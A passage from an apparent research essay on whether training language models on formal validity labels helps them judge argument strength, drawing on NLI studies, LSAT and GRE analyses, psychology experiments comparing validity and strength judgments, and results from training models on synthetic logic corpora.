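That uncertainty might track argument strength, but training on categories doesn't ensure this. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers how likely a hypothesis was given a premise, using pairs already labelled "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". The estimates varied widely among pairs with the same label. For example, two "neutral" pairs had the premise that a man is singing into a microphone. The crowdworkers put the probability that he is performing a song at 95%, and the probability that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%.

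Chen and colleagues then trained a model on roughly 500,000 pairs, replacing each label with the average probability for its category. The model's predictions clustered around those three averages and had a correlation of only 0.50 with people's judgments. Training on about 55,000 pairs with individual probabilities gave a correlation of 0.63. A validity scorer has even less information to start with, only two labels and a corpus of random words.

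*Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to make finer-grained probability estimates. The training uses graded labels and pairs of cases where one conclusion is known to be more likely than the other. It penalises the model unless it scores the more likely conclusion higher by a sufficient margin. Validity labels contain no such comparisons between invalid arguments.

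### Plausibility and invented content

The underlying language model may already be somewhat sensitive to argument strength. Jhang asked models for the probability of a hypothesis before and after an update from δ-NLI, using 15 combinations of model and settings. In all 15, the average probability moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points, and this required no training on validity.

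Some of this knowledge could affect a validity score. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether syllogisms were valid. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it rejected 98% of invalid syllogisms with false conclusions but only 67.5% of those with true ones. When it reasoned step by step first, the latter figure was 87%. They also found that the model represents validity and plausibility in similar ways internally, and that shifting its internal state towards "plausible" could make it call an invalid argument valid.

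A scorer with this bias might do better on "most strongly supported" questions, where a plausible option is often a good guess. It might do worse on sufficient assumption questions whose correct options are implausible, like the one about formal poetry. Plausibility also differs from argument strength, because a conclusion can be plausible even if the premises give it no support.

Training on invented content may remove the bias, but it may also remove some useful knowledge unless the training method limits forgetting. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) trained models to write proofs, using a successor to FLD with a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. Without a method that limits forgetting, the models did worse on a range of benchmarks than before the extra training. Morishita and colleagues think the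 invented facts displaced real ones. With such a method, the models improved, even on some abductive tasks.

*DivLogicEval* (2025) points out that a model may need common sense to answer the exam questions in ReClor and LogiQA, and it uses counterintuitive content in its own questions to make common sense less useful. A scorer that has learned to ignore plausibility would suit *DivLogicEval*'s questions better than ReClor's.

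### Three profiles

A scorer that has learned validity well might rank invalid arguments roughly at random, or by their strength, while one that has learned it badly might give high scores to anything that resembles a valid argument, for example because it repeats the passage's terms in an "if–then" sentence. These possibilities would lead to different results by question type. In the table, the experimenter picks the lowest-scoring option on weakening questions. For necessary assumption questions, in the strength column, the experimenter is assumed to negate each option and pick the one whose negation lowers the score most.

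| Question type | Judges only validity | Also tracks strength | Tracks resemblance to valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication, sufficient assumption | Near 100% | Near 100% | Above 25%, with errors on reversed conditionals |
| Necessary assumption | About 20% to 45% | Well above 25% | Somewhat above 25% |
| Most strongly supported | Slightly above 25% | Well above 25% | Somewhat above 25% |
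| Strengthen | About 25% | Well above 25% | About 25% |
| Weaken | About 25% | Well above 25% | 25% or lower |
| Explain or resolve | About 25% | Above 25% | About 25% |
| Flaw, technique, role | About 25% | About 25% | About 25% |

Weakening questions should separate the second and third columns most clearly. An option unrelated to the argument resembles a valid argument least, so the third scorer would tend to choose it. The last row is the same in every column because its options describe an argument instead of adding to it.

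*Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) suggests a more direct test of the second column. A measure of causal strength should rise when someone adds a supporting fact and fall when they add a defeater. A perfect judge of validity would usually fail this test. There is also little reason to expect a model that judges validity well to judge strength well. In the experiments that *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) compares, models with high accuracy on deduction often had low accuracy on abduction.

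The third column has a precedent in models trained on the exams themselves. For *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2023) wrote 3,003 questions about why particular ReClor options are right or wrong. Models trained on ReClor did little better than chance on them. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest the models had come to rely on superficial features of the options.

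An overall score can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose a scorer judges argument strength well enough to get 60% on necessary assumption, strengthening, weakening, "most strongly supported" and explanation questions, gets every implication and sufficient assumption question right, and guesses on the rest. It would score about 47% overall. That is close to the 45.7% in the third row of the earlier calculation, which requires no ability to judge strength, and not far above what models score when they see only the answer options.

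Results by question type are more informative but noisier, since a type with a 3% share has only about 30 test questions. *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021) reports these results for ALBERT, a language model trained on ReClor. ALBERT did worst on implication (43.8%) and much better on weakening (64.6%), almost the reverse of a perfect validity judge's profile. The researchers then added logical consequences of the passage to the input, and trained the model to distinguish passages from copies in which a logical relation had been deleted, reversed or negated. Accuracy rose to 54.3% on implication and from 56.7% to 86.7% on match-the-structure questions, but fell to 59.3% on weakening. Changes in these directions would be expected if the model had improved only at judging validity. However, accuracy on sufficient assumptions stayed at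 70%, and the large gain on match-the-structure questions amounts to only about nine more correct answers.

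## Whether judging validity and judging strength are one ability

A scorer trained on validity is more likely to judge strength well if judging validity and judging strength are one ability. To find out whether people have such an ability, test makers have checked whether candidates who do well on deductive questions also do well on the other questions, and psychologists have asked people to judge the same arguments for validity and for strength.

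### Candidates who sat the LSAT

Until June 2024, everyone who took the LSAT answered both logic games, which were purely deductive, and Logical Reasoning questions, many of which are about argument strength. Factor analysis identifies groups of questions on which the same people tend to succeed. If one ability explained performance on the whole test, a single group should account for most of the pattern in people's results.

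Camilli, Wang and Fesq (1992), in *The Effects of Dimensionality on True Score Conversion Tables*, analysed six forms of the LSAT and found two factors on each. They interpreted the factors as deductive and inductive reasoning, "inductive" being psychologists' usual term for reasoning that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The second factor made little practical difference to the conversion tables LSAC uses to make scores from different forms comparable. Tables that assumed one ability were very similar to tables that allowed for two. The same researchers returned to the question in a journal article, *The Effects of Dimensionality on Equating the Law School Admission Test* (1995).

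Douglas, Kim and colleagues (1999), in *LSAT Dimensionality Analysis*, applied a different set of statistical methods to three forms from 1991 and 1992. They also found two main groups of questions, but described them by section. Logical Reasoning and Reading Comprehension formed the larger group, and the logic games formed the other. They found some evidence that Logical Reasoning and Reading Comprehension were distinct from each other, and one method divided the test into three groups on two of the forms.

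The split may therefore have little to do with deduction. Candidates usually solved the games by drawing diagrams, whereas the other two sections consist of dense prose. A candidate who reads slowly but likes puzzles would do better on the games for reasons unrelated to validity. Logical Reasoning went mostly with Reading Comprehension, even though Plumer estimated that it usually contained many deductive questions. If the second group were based on deduction, those questions should have joined the games. However, Douglas and colleagues found some weaker groupings inside Logical Reasoning, so its deductive questions could still differ slightly from the rest.

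The answer also depends on who takes the test. In *Assessing the Effect of Multidimensionality on IRT True-Score Equating* (1995), a model that treated the games as testing one ability and the other two sections as testing another fitted the responses of African-American and white candidates, but the responses of Hispanic candidates required a more complex model.

Correlations between section scores give a more detailed picture. LSAC's *LSAT Item-Type Validity Study* used data on applicants to law schools for the classes entering in 2008 to 2010, and adjusted for the different lengths of the sections:

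| Sections | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Logical Reasoning and Reading Comprehension | 0.736 |
| Logical Reasoning and logic games | 0.566 |
| Reading Comprehension and logic games | 0.444 |

Logical Reasoning has more in common with the games than Reading Comprehension does. A partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores go together among people with the same third score, makes this clearer. For the games and Reading Comprehension, among candidates with equal Logical Reasoning scores, it is

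(0.444 − 0.566 × 0.736) / √((1 − 0.566²)(1 − 0.736²)) ≈ 0.05.

So Logical Reasoning accounts for nearly everything that the other two sections share. Among candidates with equal Reading Comprehension scores, the same formula gives a correlation of 0.39 between the games and Logical Reasoning. Reading skill, at least as the LSAT measures it, can't explain that overlap. Skill at deduction might explain it, but so might the ability to work quickly or keep several conditions in mind at once.

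When LSAC recalculated past scores without the logic games, most changed by a point or less, and their correlation with first-year law school grades changed by less than 0.01. This is weak evidence that the games measured nothing separate, because the old and new scores shared three of their four sections. The games were also the worst predictor of first-year grades, with a correlation of 0.277, compared with 0.511 for Logical Reasoning, so removing them could weaken the prediction only slightly even if they measured a separate ability.

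### Judging the same arguments both ways

In a laboratory, psychologists can keep the arguments the same and change only the question. Rips (2001), in *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, asked some people whether arguments were deductively correct and others whether the same arguments were strong. They included pairs like this:

- Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean. So Jill rolls in the mud.
- Jill rolls in the mud. So Jill rolls in the mud and gets dirty.

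The argument about getting clean is valid, and the one about getting dirty isn't. People who judged correctness preferred the valid argument, but people who judged strength preferred the invalid one.

Rips was testing the theory that people place every argument on a single mental scale. On this theory, an argument must be fairly high on the scale to count as strong and higher still to count as valid. Asking about validity instead of strength raises the threshold but doesn't move the arguments, so it shouldn't reverse the order of two arguments.

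The reversal may have a simpler explanation. Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, suggest that people who judge strength are more likely to bring in what they know about mud. Both groups might then use the same scale but draw on different information. Ranking the valid argument lower is also odd if strength is measured by probability, because anyone who accepts that Jill rolled in the mud and got clean has to give the conclusion a probability of 1. The participants may have marked the argument down for its strange premise, which candidates are not supposed to do when an exam question includes the words "if true".

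In their first experiment, Heit and Rotello replaced phrases such as "Jill rolls in the mud" with "Jill does D", so that knowledge of the world would not help. Forty students at the University of Warwick decided whether each of eight arguments was valid, and another forty decided whether each was strong. A second experiment, with 48 students in each group, used arguments about categories, such as "All birds have property C, therefore all robins have property C".

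They measured how well each group told valid arguments from invalid ones with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The measure d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of valid arguments that people accept and F is the share of invalid ones. z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes 2 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose people who judge strength accept 98% of the valid arguments and 50% of the invalid ones, so d′ is 2 − 0 = 2. If judging validity only raises the threshold for acceptance by one standard deviation, the shares fall to 84% and 16%, and d′ is still 1 − (−1) = 2. The simplest form of the single-scale theory therefore predicts the same d′ for both questions.

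The results did not fit this prediction. The table also includes a later experiment by Rotello and Heit (2009) and one reported in Lassiter and Goodman's *How many kinds of reasoning?* (2012).

| Experiment | Question | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heit and Rotello, letters | Valid? | 89% | 22% | 1.68 |
| | Strong? | 93% | 55% | 0.93 |
| Heit and Rotello, categories | Valid? | 92% | 24% | 1.69 |
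| | Strong? | 88% | 57% | 0.78 |
| Rotello and Heit, 2009 | Valid? | 94% | 6% | 3.31 |
| | Strong? | 95% | 17% | 2.56 |
| Lassiter and Goodman | Necessary? | 82% | 41% | 1.15 |
| | Plausible? | 94% | 82% | 0.63 |

(Heit and Rotello calculated d′ for each participant and then averaged, so their values differ from those the group percentages would give.)

In every experiment, d′ was lower when people judged strength than when they judged validity. An invalid argument can be strong, so this doesn't mean they reasoned worse about strength. If all robins have some biological property, that is a fair reason to think all birds have it, and the 60% of responses that called such arguments strong weren't obviously mistakes. They lower d′ only because it is calculated with validity as the right answer to both questions.

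### One scale or two

The prediction of equal d′ also depends on valid and invalid arguments being equally spread out along the scale. Heit and Rotello's participants rated their confidence in each answer, and the ratings suggest that valid arguments were more spread out. In that case, a stricter threshold can raise d′ even with only one scale. For example, suppose the invalid arguments have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the valid ones have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the threshold at 0, d′ is 3/1.5 − 0 = 2. With the threshold at 1, it is (3 − 1)/1.5 − (−1), or about 2.33.

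The difference in spread works in the right direction but is probably too small to explain the whole gap between the two questions. In the category experiment, it would produce a gap of only about 0.25, and the actual gap was 0.91.

Lassiter and Goodman defend a single scale in another way, by looking at what the words in the question mean. They put the important word into the conclusion, as in "So, it is plausible that horses have enzyme X", and replaced "plausible" with "possible", "likely", "probable", "necessary" or "certain" in other versions. They analysed 10,185 judgments from 485 native English speakers. In their model, the probability of a conclusion given the premises is the only scale, and each word M raises it to a power:

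Pr(it is M that C | A) = Pr(C | A)^α.

A larger power α makes the word more demanding. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the power is, so the choice of word should matter little for valid arguments and a lot for arguments of intermediate strength. The fitted powers, relative to conclusions without any such word, were 1.38 for "necessary" and 0.24 for "plausible". A conclusion that scores 0.5 without either word would score 0.38 with "necessary" and 0.85 with "plausible". The model, which also allows for some random answers, therefore predicts different values of d′ for the two words from one scale, and in the experiment "necessary" did give a higher d′ than "plausible".

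The data did not fully fit the model. People accepted only 82% of valid arguments when the conclusion contained "necessary", even though the conclusions had to be true if the premises were. The model also implies that changing the word never changes the order of the arguments, but the average rank correlation between words was 0.53. Random variation would lower that figure even if the model were right.

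Rotello, Heit and Kelly (2019), in *Do modals identify better models?*, tested a later version of this model in three large experiments. It fitted worse than the alternatives, and they preferred a model with two scales. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They compared a large set of models on three collections of data and rejected every two-scale model they could test. The only model that accounted for all three collections had a single scale of argument strength, with separate thresholds for the two judgments. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, also argue for a single process, based on three experiments.

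Most psychologists who infer that people judge validity and strength by two different processes do so because changing the question, or the time allowed, affects some arguments more than others. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, object that this is evidence for two processes only if equal steps on the mental scale produce equal changes in the percentage of people who accept an argument, which is impossible because percentages stop at 0 and 100. It is safer to assume only that arguments higher on the scale are accepted at least as often. If people use one scale for both judgments, the arguments should then come in the same order for validity as for strength, and only a reliable change of order is evidence against a single scale. By this standard, many of the results that other psychologists had cited as evidence for two kinds of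 reasoning no longer supported that conclusion.

Heit and Rotello's category experiment passes this test:

| Type of argument, with an example | Judged valid | Judged strong |
|---|---|---|
| All birds have it, so all robins do | 94% | 90% |
| All birds have it, so all penguins do | 89% | 85% |
| All robins have it, so all birds do | 25% | 60% |
| All penguins have it, so all birds do | 24% | 53% |

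The order is the same in both columns, so these percentages are compatible with a single scale despite the large difference in d′. People were also slightly less willing to accept a valid argument about an untypical bird, even when they were asked about validity. Typicality has no bearing on validity here, since penguins are birds just as much as robins are.

Rips's reversal is harder to explain with a single scale, because the order of the arguments did change. Lassiter and Goodman point out that neither they nor Heit and Rotello found a similar effect, though they think the reversal could be real and due to differences in the materials. The dispute is still open, and settling it depends more on arguments like the two about Jill, where knowledge of the world and logical form support opposite judgments, than on further comparisons of d′.

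Even if people judge validity and strength on a single scale, validity training wouldn't be a good way to teach strength. Someone who can already place arguments on a scale of strength can judge validity by setting a high threshold. A scorer that learns from validity labels has to infer the scale from them, and the labels don't rank the arguments below the threshold.

These experiments also leave open whether people who are good at judging validity are good at judging strength. In Rips's experiments and in Heit and Rotello's, each person judged either validity or strength, so the results can't be used to compare one person's skill at both.

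### What makes exam problems hard

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for graduate schools, used to have questions much like the LSAT's. In *Mental Models and Logical Reasoning Problems in the GRE*, Yang and Johnson-Laird (2001) examined 120 of these questions and ran four experiments with Princeton undergraduates who had no training in logic. In their theory, people reason by imagining possibilities that fit the text, and often imagine only one. They can easily reject a conclusion that contradicts the text, because it fits none of these possibilities. But if a conclusion could be true without having to be, it fits at least one, so people may accept it without looking for a possibility in which it is false.

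In one experiment, Yang and Johnson-Laird gave 32 students problems with five options. In easy problems, they replaced a wrong option that contradicted the text with one that was compatible with it, and accuracy fell from 99% to 78%. They made the opposite change to hard problems, and accuracy rose from 53% to 70%.

Two further experiments, with 20 students each, removed the options and asked only whether a single conclusion followed. These are the percentages of invalid conclusions that the students correctly rejected:

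| Problems | Conclusion contradicts the text | Conclusion could be true |
|---|---|---|
| Easy on the GRE | 83% | 53% |
| Hard on the GRE | 90% | 58% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the students could barely recognise an invalid conclusion when it was compatible with the text. The two kinds of invalid conclusion correspond to FLD's "disproved" and "unknown" items. A two-class scorer groups these together, but they were very different tasks for these students.

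Another experiment compared two tasks that involve checking the validity of the same argument. In one problem, 200 corporations with high incomes gave 77% of all corporate gifts to American higher education in 1985, and 14 Japanese corporations that earned income in at least 27 countries gave 26%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one corporation must belong to both groups. Some students saw both facts and judged whether this conclusion had to be true. Others saw the first fact and the conclusion, and judged whether the argument necessarily held if it assumed the second fact. Both versions have the same premises and conclusion, so a validity scorer that assembled them into an argument should score them the same. Over 12 such problems, the 20 students were about equally accurate on both tasks, but they took around 3.3 minutes when looking for a missing premise and 2.8 minutes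 when judging a conclusion. They also rated the missing-premise task as harder. How hard people find a question therefore depends on more than how hard the underlying argument is to check.

Yang and Johnson-Laird describe the correct options in these inference problems as valid, but they let the reader add general knowledge. In one problem, the reader learns that children born blind start smiling socially at about the same age as other children, and must choose the hypothesis this supports. The correct option is that smiling depends on an inborn trait. Their proof is deductivism in practice, since four of its eight lines are general knowledge, including the claims that any behaviour is either inborn or learned and that blind children would take longer to learn to smile. The last step is valid, but a sceptical reader could say that some behaviour is partly inborn and partly learned.

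A problem about lobsters raises the same difficulty. Lobsters usually grow one large crusher claw and one small cutter claw. When researchers made young lobsters exercise one claw, that claw usually became the crusher, and when the lobsters exercised both equally, most grew two cutters. The text best supports the option that young lobsters usually exercise one claw more than the other. A tempting wrong option is that exercise doesn't determine which claw becomes the crusher. Yang and Johnson-Laird classify this option as compatible with the text. Strictly, it is, but the first lobster experiment is strong evidence against it. The correct option isn't strictly entailed either, because something else might produce the crusher in the wild. A student who chooses correctly between the two is comparing how strongly the text supports each. The results on wrong options therefore include some errors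 about strength, even though the theory behind their study is about validity.

They did not test problems that require identifying a weakness in an argument. These problems would have to differ in content from the other kinds, so it might not be possible to compare their difficulty fairly.

### Recognising fallacies

A more recent study, *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* (Berkle, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023), did test the same people on several kinds of bad argument. In it, 267 trainee teachers and 56 business economics students judged whether short arguments, some of which contained a fallacy, were cogent, and briefly explained each answer.

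The researchers expected two sorts of fallacy. Formal fallacies and overgeneralisations are both invalid and weak, so a reader who checks either property has a reason to reject them. Circular arguments are valid but give no independent support for their conclusions, and the researchers grouped irrelevant arguments with them, reasoning that these can also be valid. The students' answers fit this division. Students who were better at spotting formal fallacies tended to be better at spotting overgeneralisations, and this skill formed a separate dimension from skill at spotting circular and irrelevant arguments.

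This is the most direct evidence for two abilities, because it compares the same people's performance on arguments where validity and support agree and on arguments where they don't. Someone who judged only validity, and did so perfectly, would catch every formal fallacy and overgeneralisation but miss every circular argument. However, some examples don't fit their labels well. One argument labelled irrelevant is that digital change is making logical thinking more important, because England and Australia have put logic into their school curricula. That argument isn't valid as it stands.

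One of the arguments labelled a formal fallacy is also stronger than that label implies. Its premise is that, in experiments, learners with high confidence in success were significantly more likely to choose difficult tasks. Its conclusion is that learners with low confidence would be more likely to choose easier ones. Written as "if A then B, so if not A then not B", the argument looks like it makes the same mistake as the ReClor item about the purpose of laws. But if "more likely" means more likely than learners with low confidence, the premise already contains most of the conclusion, and a student who accepted the argument may have read it correctly.

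### Asking language models the same questions

When Yang and Johnson-Laird wrote their paper, no computer program could take a GRE problem as printed and reason its way to the answer. Language models now can, and they show some of the same confusions as people. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes discuss an experiment from 2005 in which people judged pairs of syllogisms like these:

- No healthy people are unhappy. Some astronauts are unhappy. So some astronauts are not healthy people.
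- No healthy people are unhappy. Some astronauts are unhappy. So some healthy people are not astronauts.

An argument can be valid but have a conclusion that people find hard to believe, or invalid but have an obviously true one. In an experiment with such arguments, time pressure made validity matter less and believability matter more in people's judgments, which the psychologists took as a sign of two processes. Yet the four combinations of validity and believability came in nearly the same order with and without time pressure, so people could also have produced these results by judging every argument on a single scale that combines validity and believability.

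The bias that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-32B is a similar mixture. That model is from 2024, and much stronger ones exist now, so the size of its bias is a poor guide to current models. The paired questions in *DERELAB* come closer to separating the two judgments, and several models gave answers to them that didn't fit together.

If models that do well on deductive questions also do well on defeasible ones, that is limited evidence of a single ability, because larger and better-trained models may do well on most things, much as quick candidates may do well on every section of the LSAT. *Wiring the 'Why'* reports low abduction scores from models that are good at deduction. This is more informative because it suggests separate abilities, though the abductive tasks may simply be harder.

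Rips's design would suit a language model well. An experimenter can give the same model the same argument in separate sessions, asking in one whether the conclusion must be true and in the other how likely it is. If the valid argument about Jill getting clean ranks above another argument on validity but below it on strength, the model isn't using a single ranking for both questions. Repeating the test after validity training would show whether the training changed only the validity judgments or the strength judgments too.

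## Training on formal logic and testing on exam questions

Several research groups have trained language models on formal logic and then tested them on ordinary arguments, sometimes including exam questions. Most of these groups trained models to generate answers. Such a model can learn to write better solutions without getting better at judging someone else's argument, so its gains are only indirect evidence of how a model trained to score arguments would perform. Fewer experiments used scoring models, and the main one included no exam questions.

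### Valid syllogisms and GPT-2

Critical thinking textbooks usually assume that learning deduction helps students learn more advanced skills. Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, asked whether the same is true of language models. They wrote 71 valid argument schemes, and a program turned these into short texts by filling in names and properties. In one text, every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James, and no classmate of James is a classmate of Theodore, so no workmate of Brad is a classmate of Theodore. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the text of up to 36,000 such arguments, mixed with an equal number of snippets from news stories and books.

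This training taught GPT-2, a text-generation model, to complete valid arguments. The corpus contained no invalid arguments, so the model could not learn to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

The largest model improved even on schemes that were missing from its training data. On these, it completed the last property in the conclusion correctly 85% of the time, up from 21% before training. When it also had to work out whether the conclusion contained a "not", it was right 60% of the time, up from 11%. But it also wrote the exact opposite of the correct conclusion 17% of the time, up from 1.5%. In another test, Betz and colleagues gave it the premises that every philosopher is mortal and that Hermes is not mortal. It concluded that Hermes is not a philosopher in all 100 attempts, compared with 2 in 100 for the untrained model.

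They then gave the models several existing tests with no further training. To get an answer, they measured how much a prompt p lowered the perplexity of each possible completion c. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words) with probability Pr, it is Pr^(−1/n). The model's answer was the one with the lowest value of

PP(c | p) / PP(c).

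Suppose an option four tokens long has a probability of 1 in 10,000 by itself and 1 in 625 after the passage. Its perplexity falls from 10 to 5, so the ratio is 0.5. Betz and colleagues compare this ratio to philosophers' measures of how far evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. The ratio is therefore closer to a measure of strength than of validity, although it is based on the probability of the option's wording rather than the probability that its claim is true.

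Training helped on the simplest tests. On the GLUE diagnostics, where a model classifies one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither, accuracy rose by 5 to 17 percentage points depending on model size. (In the paper's abstract, the largest gain is 15.) On SNLI, a similar test, accuracy rose by up to 8 points for the two smaller models but fell for the largest.

Training had no effect on performance on LogiQA, the questions from China's civil service examination. It also made no clear difference on a test of unstated premises, in which the model reads an informal argument and chooses which of two premises the argument depends on. In one item, the argument is that Miss America is good for women because it gives out scholarships, and the two premises are "scholarships would give women a chance to study" and "scholarships would take women from the home".

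Betz and colleagues explain that critical thinking involves more than deduction, so nobody should expect a corpus of simple deductions to produce an accomplished reasoner. They also point out that their arguments state every premise, whereas these two tests involve unstated ones. This second point explains the Miss America item well. Both options would connect the scholarships to some conclusion about women, and choosing between them requires knowing that studying is good for people.

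The explanation fits LogiQA less well, because Liu and colleagues classified all of its test questions as deductive. GPT-2 may have been too weak to process the passages well enough to answer the questions, in which case training on logic would not raise its score, even if it would help a stronger model. At the time, the best model trained on LogiQA itself scored only 35%, compared with 25% for guessing.

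Three years later, *Exploring Self-supervised Logic-enhanced Training for Large Language Models* (2023) reported that extra training did improve zero-shot scores on ReClor and on the second version of LogiQA. One model with 11 billion parameters reached 54% on the LogiQA test set, 1.3 points above ChatGPT. But self-supervised training takes its targets from the text, not from labels produced by a logic program, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of training on validity labels.

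### A hundred thousand generated proofs

The best evidence from formal logic comes from a 2024 study by Morishita and colleagues, who trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on 100,000 examples from the successor to FLD. Each trained model is again a generator that writes a proof and then gives one of FLD's three labels, which are equally common in the corpus. The corpus uses about 50 deduction rules, and its proofs have up to eight steps.

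Training raised the larger model's average on nine logic tests from 57.4% to 66.1%. The table gives the results for each test.

| Test | 70B before | 70B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustLR | 49.6% | 81.6% | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| LogicNLI | 34.9% | 50.9% | 28.5% | 42.0% |
| AbductionRules | 84.0% | 95.7% | 52.4% | 85.5% |
| FOLIO | 58.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| LogiQA, second version | 64.3% | 69.4% | 39.6% | 42.8% |
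| AR-LSAT | 21.5% | 25.0% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| ReClor | 33.7% | 36.3% | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| ART | 85.4% | 85.5% | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| bAbI deduction | 83.8% | 83.5% | 48.7% | 55.8% |

RobustLR and LogicNLI account for 61% of the 70B model's total gain. Both test deduction from stated facts and rules, and so closely resemble the training corpus. The three exam sets account for 14%, with average gains of 3.7 points for the 70B model and 1.4 for the 8B model.

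Among the exam sets, scores improved most on LogiQA, as would be expected if the training mainly taught deduction. They improved less on AR-LSAT, even though it consists of the LSAT's old logic games and is purely deductive. After training, the 70B model still answered only a quarter of the AR-LSAT questions correctly, and guessing among the five options would get a fifth. The games require a solver to keep track of many arrangements at once, and a model that can't do this may gain little from being better at single steps.

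The ReClor scores are strangely low. Before the extra training, the 70B model got 64% on LogiQA but only 34% on ReClor, less than the roughly 42% that Yu and colleagues' models reached after training on the answer options alone. Some of the difficulty probably came from the multiple-choice format or from how the test extracted an answer. If so, the scores are a poor measure of how well the model judged the arguments, and part of the 2.6-point gain could have come from handling the format better.

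Better judgments of validity could also have produced the whole gain. Implication and sufficient assumption questions make up 7.6% of ReClor's test set. If accuracy on them doubled from 34% to 68% and stayed the same on all other questions, the overall score would rise by 2.6 points.

### What the non-proofs contributed

A model trained only on valid arguments could learn to call every argument valid. To prevent this, the corpus includes "unknown" items and distractors that look like the premises of a proof but lack something the proof needs. For instance, the proof might use the fact "if F, then H", and the distractor might be "if F and G, then H". A careless reader who knows only F could wrongly conclude H from the distractor, which also requires G.

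Morishita and colleagues trained the 8B model on a version of the corpus without this design feature. It averaged 49.9% on the logic tests, compared with 52.2% after training on the full corpus and 42.8% with no extra training, so the feature accounted for about a quarter of the gain. When they instead trained the model on a version with less variety in its deduction rules, it scored 1.8 points lower than with the full corpus. They report these comparisons only as averages over groups of tests, so the effect on exam questions could be larger or smaller.

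One corrected mistake illustrates what a model is supposed to learn from the distractors. The facts include that Rhett is lazy and not modest, and that anyone who is modest or not confused is not eager. The hypothesis is that Rhett is confused. Before training, the 70B model classified the hypothesis as following from the facts. After training, it correctly answered "neutral", because the facts neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis. Exam candidates need this skill to reject an option that merely could be true, the kind that Yang and Johnson-Laird's students found so hard to recognise.

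### Shared fundamentals or practice?

Morishita and colleagues were surprised that training on deduction improved abduction. They suggest that the two look different but share fundamentals of logic. If that were true in general, a validity scorer should have an advantage on exam questions that ask for an explanation.

However, the 70B model's gains on the two abduction tests differed, at 11.7 points on AbductionRules and 0.1 on ART. In AbductionRules, the model reads artificial facts and rules and has to supply a missing fact that would explain an observation. It can do this by running a deduction backwards, finding the rule that leads to the observation and then checking which of the rule's conditions has not been stated. In ART, the model reads about two events in an everyday story and chooses the more plausible of two accounts of what happened between them. Both accounts may fit the events,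 so the model has to compare how likely they are.

The shared fundamentals therefore seem to be deductive. ART is the closer match for exam items like the one about headlights, whose options also differ in how well they explain the facts. The 8B model gained 2.7 points on ART, which may be a small sign that the training improves more than deduction. The 70B model was already at 85%, so it had less room to improve.

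Practice at answering tests can't explain much of the gain. The training labels "proved", "disproved" and "unknown" correspond closely to the "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" of the language-inference tests, so a model might improve just by getting used to choosing among them. But when Morishita and colleagues trained the 70B model in the same way on an older formal-logic corpus with the same kinds of labels, its average on the logic tests rose only from 57.4% to 57.7%. The tests also put a few solved examples in the prompt, so the untrained model also saw the format.

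This comparison doesn't rule out that the model learned other useful habits, such as reading every premise closely and not stopping at the first plausible answer. These habits would help on every type of exam question, including those about strength, even if the model learned nothing about strength itself. The paper gives no separate exam scores for the older corpus, so we can't tell whether the exam results depended on the richer one.

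For everyday language, Morishita and colleagues offer an explanation close to deductivism. In one SNLI item, the premise is that a woman is dancing with her partner, and the hypothesis is that a woman is moving. The 70B model got this right after training on the corpus but not before. The researchers reason that the model already had the knowledge that anyone who dances is moving, and learned from the corpus how to combine such knowledge with what the text states. The corpus's random words can't teach the model anything about dancing, so that knowledge must have come from earlier training.

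That is plausible for the dancing example, where only one premise is missing and it is certain. It is less helpful where several missing premises compete. The trained model still got a school science question wrong that asks which feature is *least* critical to a beaver building its home in water: waterproof fur, webbed hind feet, large sharp teeth or a wide flat tail. The official answer is the teeth. Morishita and colleagues observe that a reasonable case can be made for each feature, including the teeth, which beavers need to cut down trees, and that the model then has to decide which case fits the question worst. They conclude that logic training doesn't teach this procedure and that models need further training for it. Most strengthening and weakening questions also require comparing reasonable cases.

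### Scorers trained on formal labels

FoVer is the clearest example of a scorer trained on formal labels and tested on informal reasoning. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* describes its training set, which contains 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, from solutions written by language models. Half of the steps come from problems in Morishita and colleagues' newer corpus, with labels from Z3. The rest come from mathematical word problems written in formal code, with labels from Isabelle.

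Z3, a solver, checks each step of a solution separately. Suppose the facts are A, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and a model has to show that C follows. The model correctly infers B from A and "if A, then B", but then infers C from B and "if A, then B", when it should have cited "if B, then C". To check a step, Z3 searches for a way to make the step's premises true and its conclusion false. It finds none for the first step, which is labeled "correct". The second step doesn't get that label, because B and "if A, then B" can both be true when C is false.

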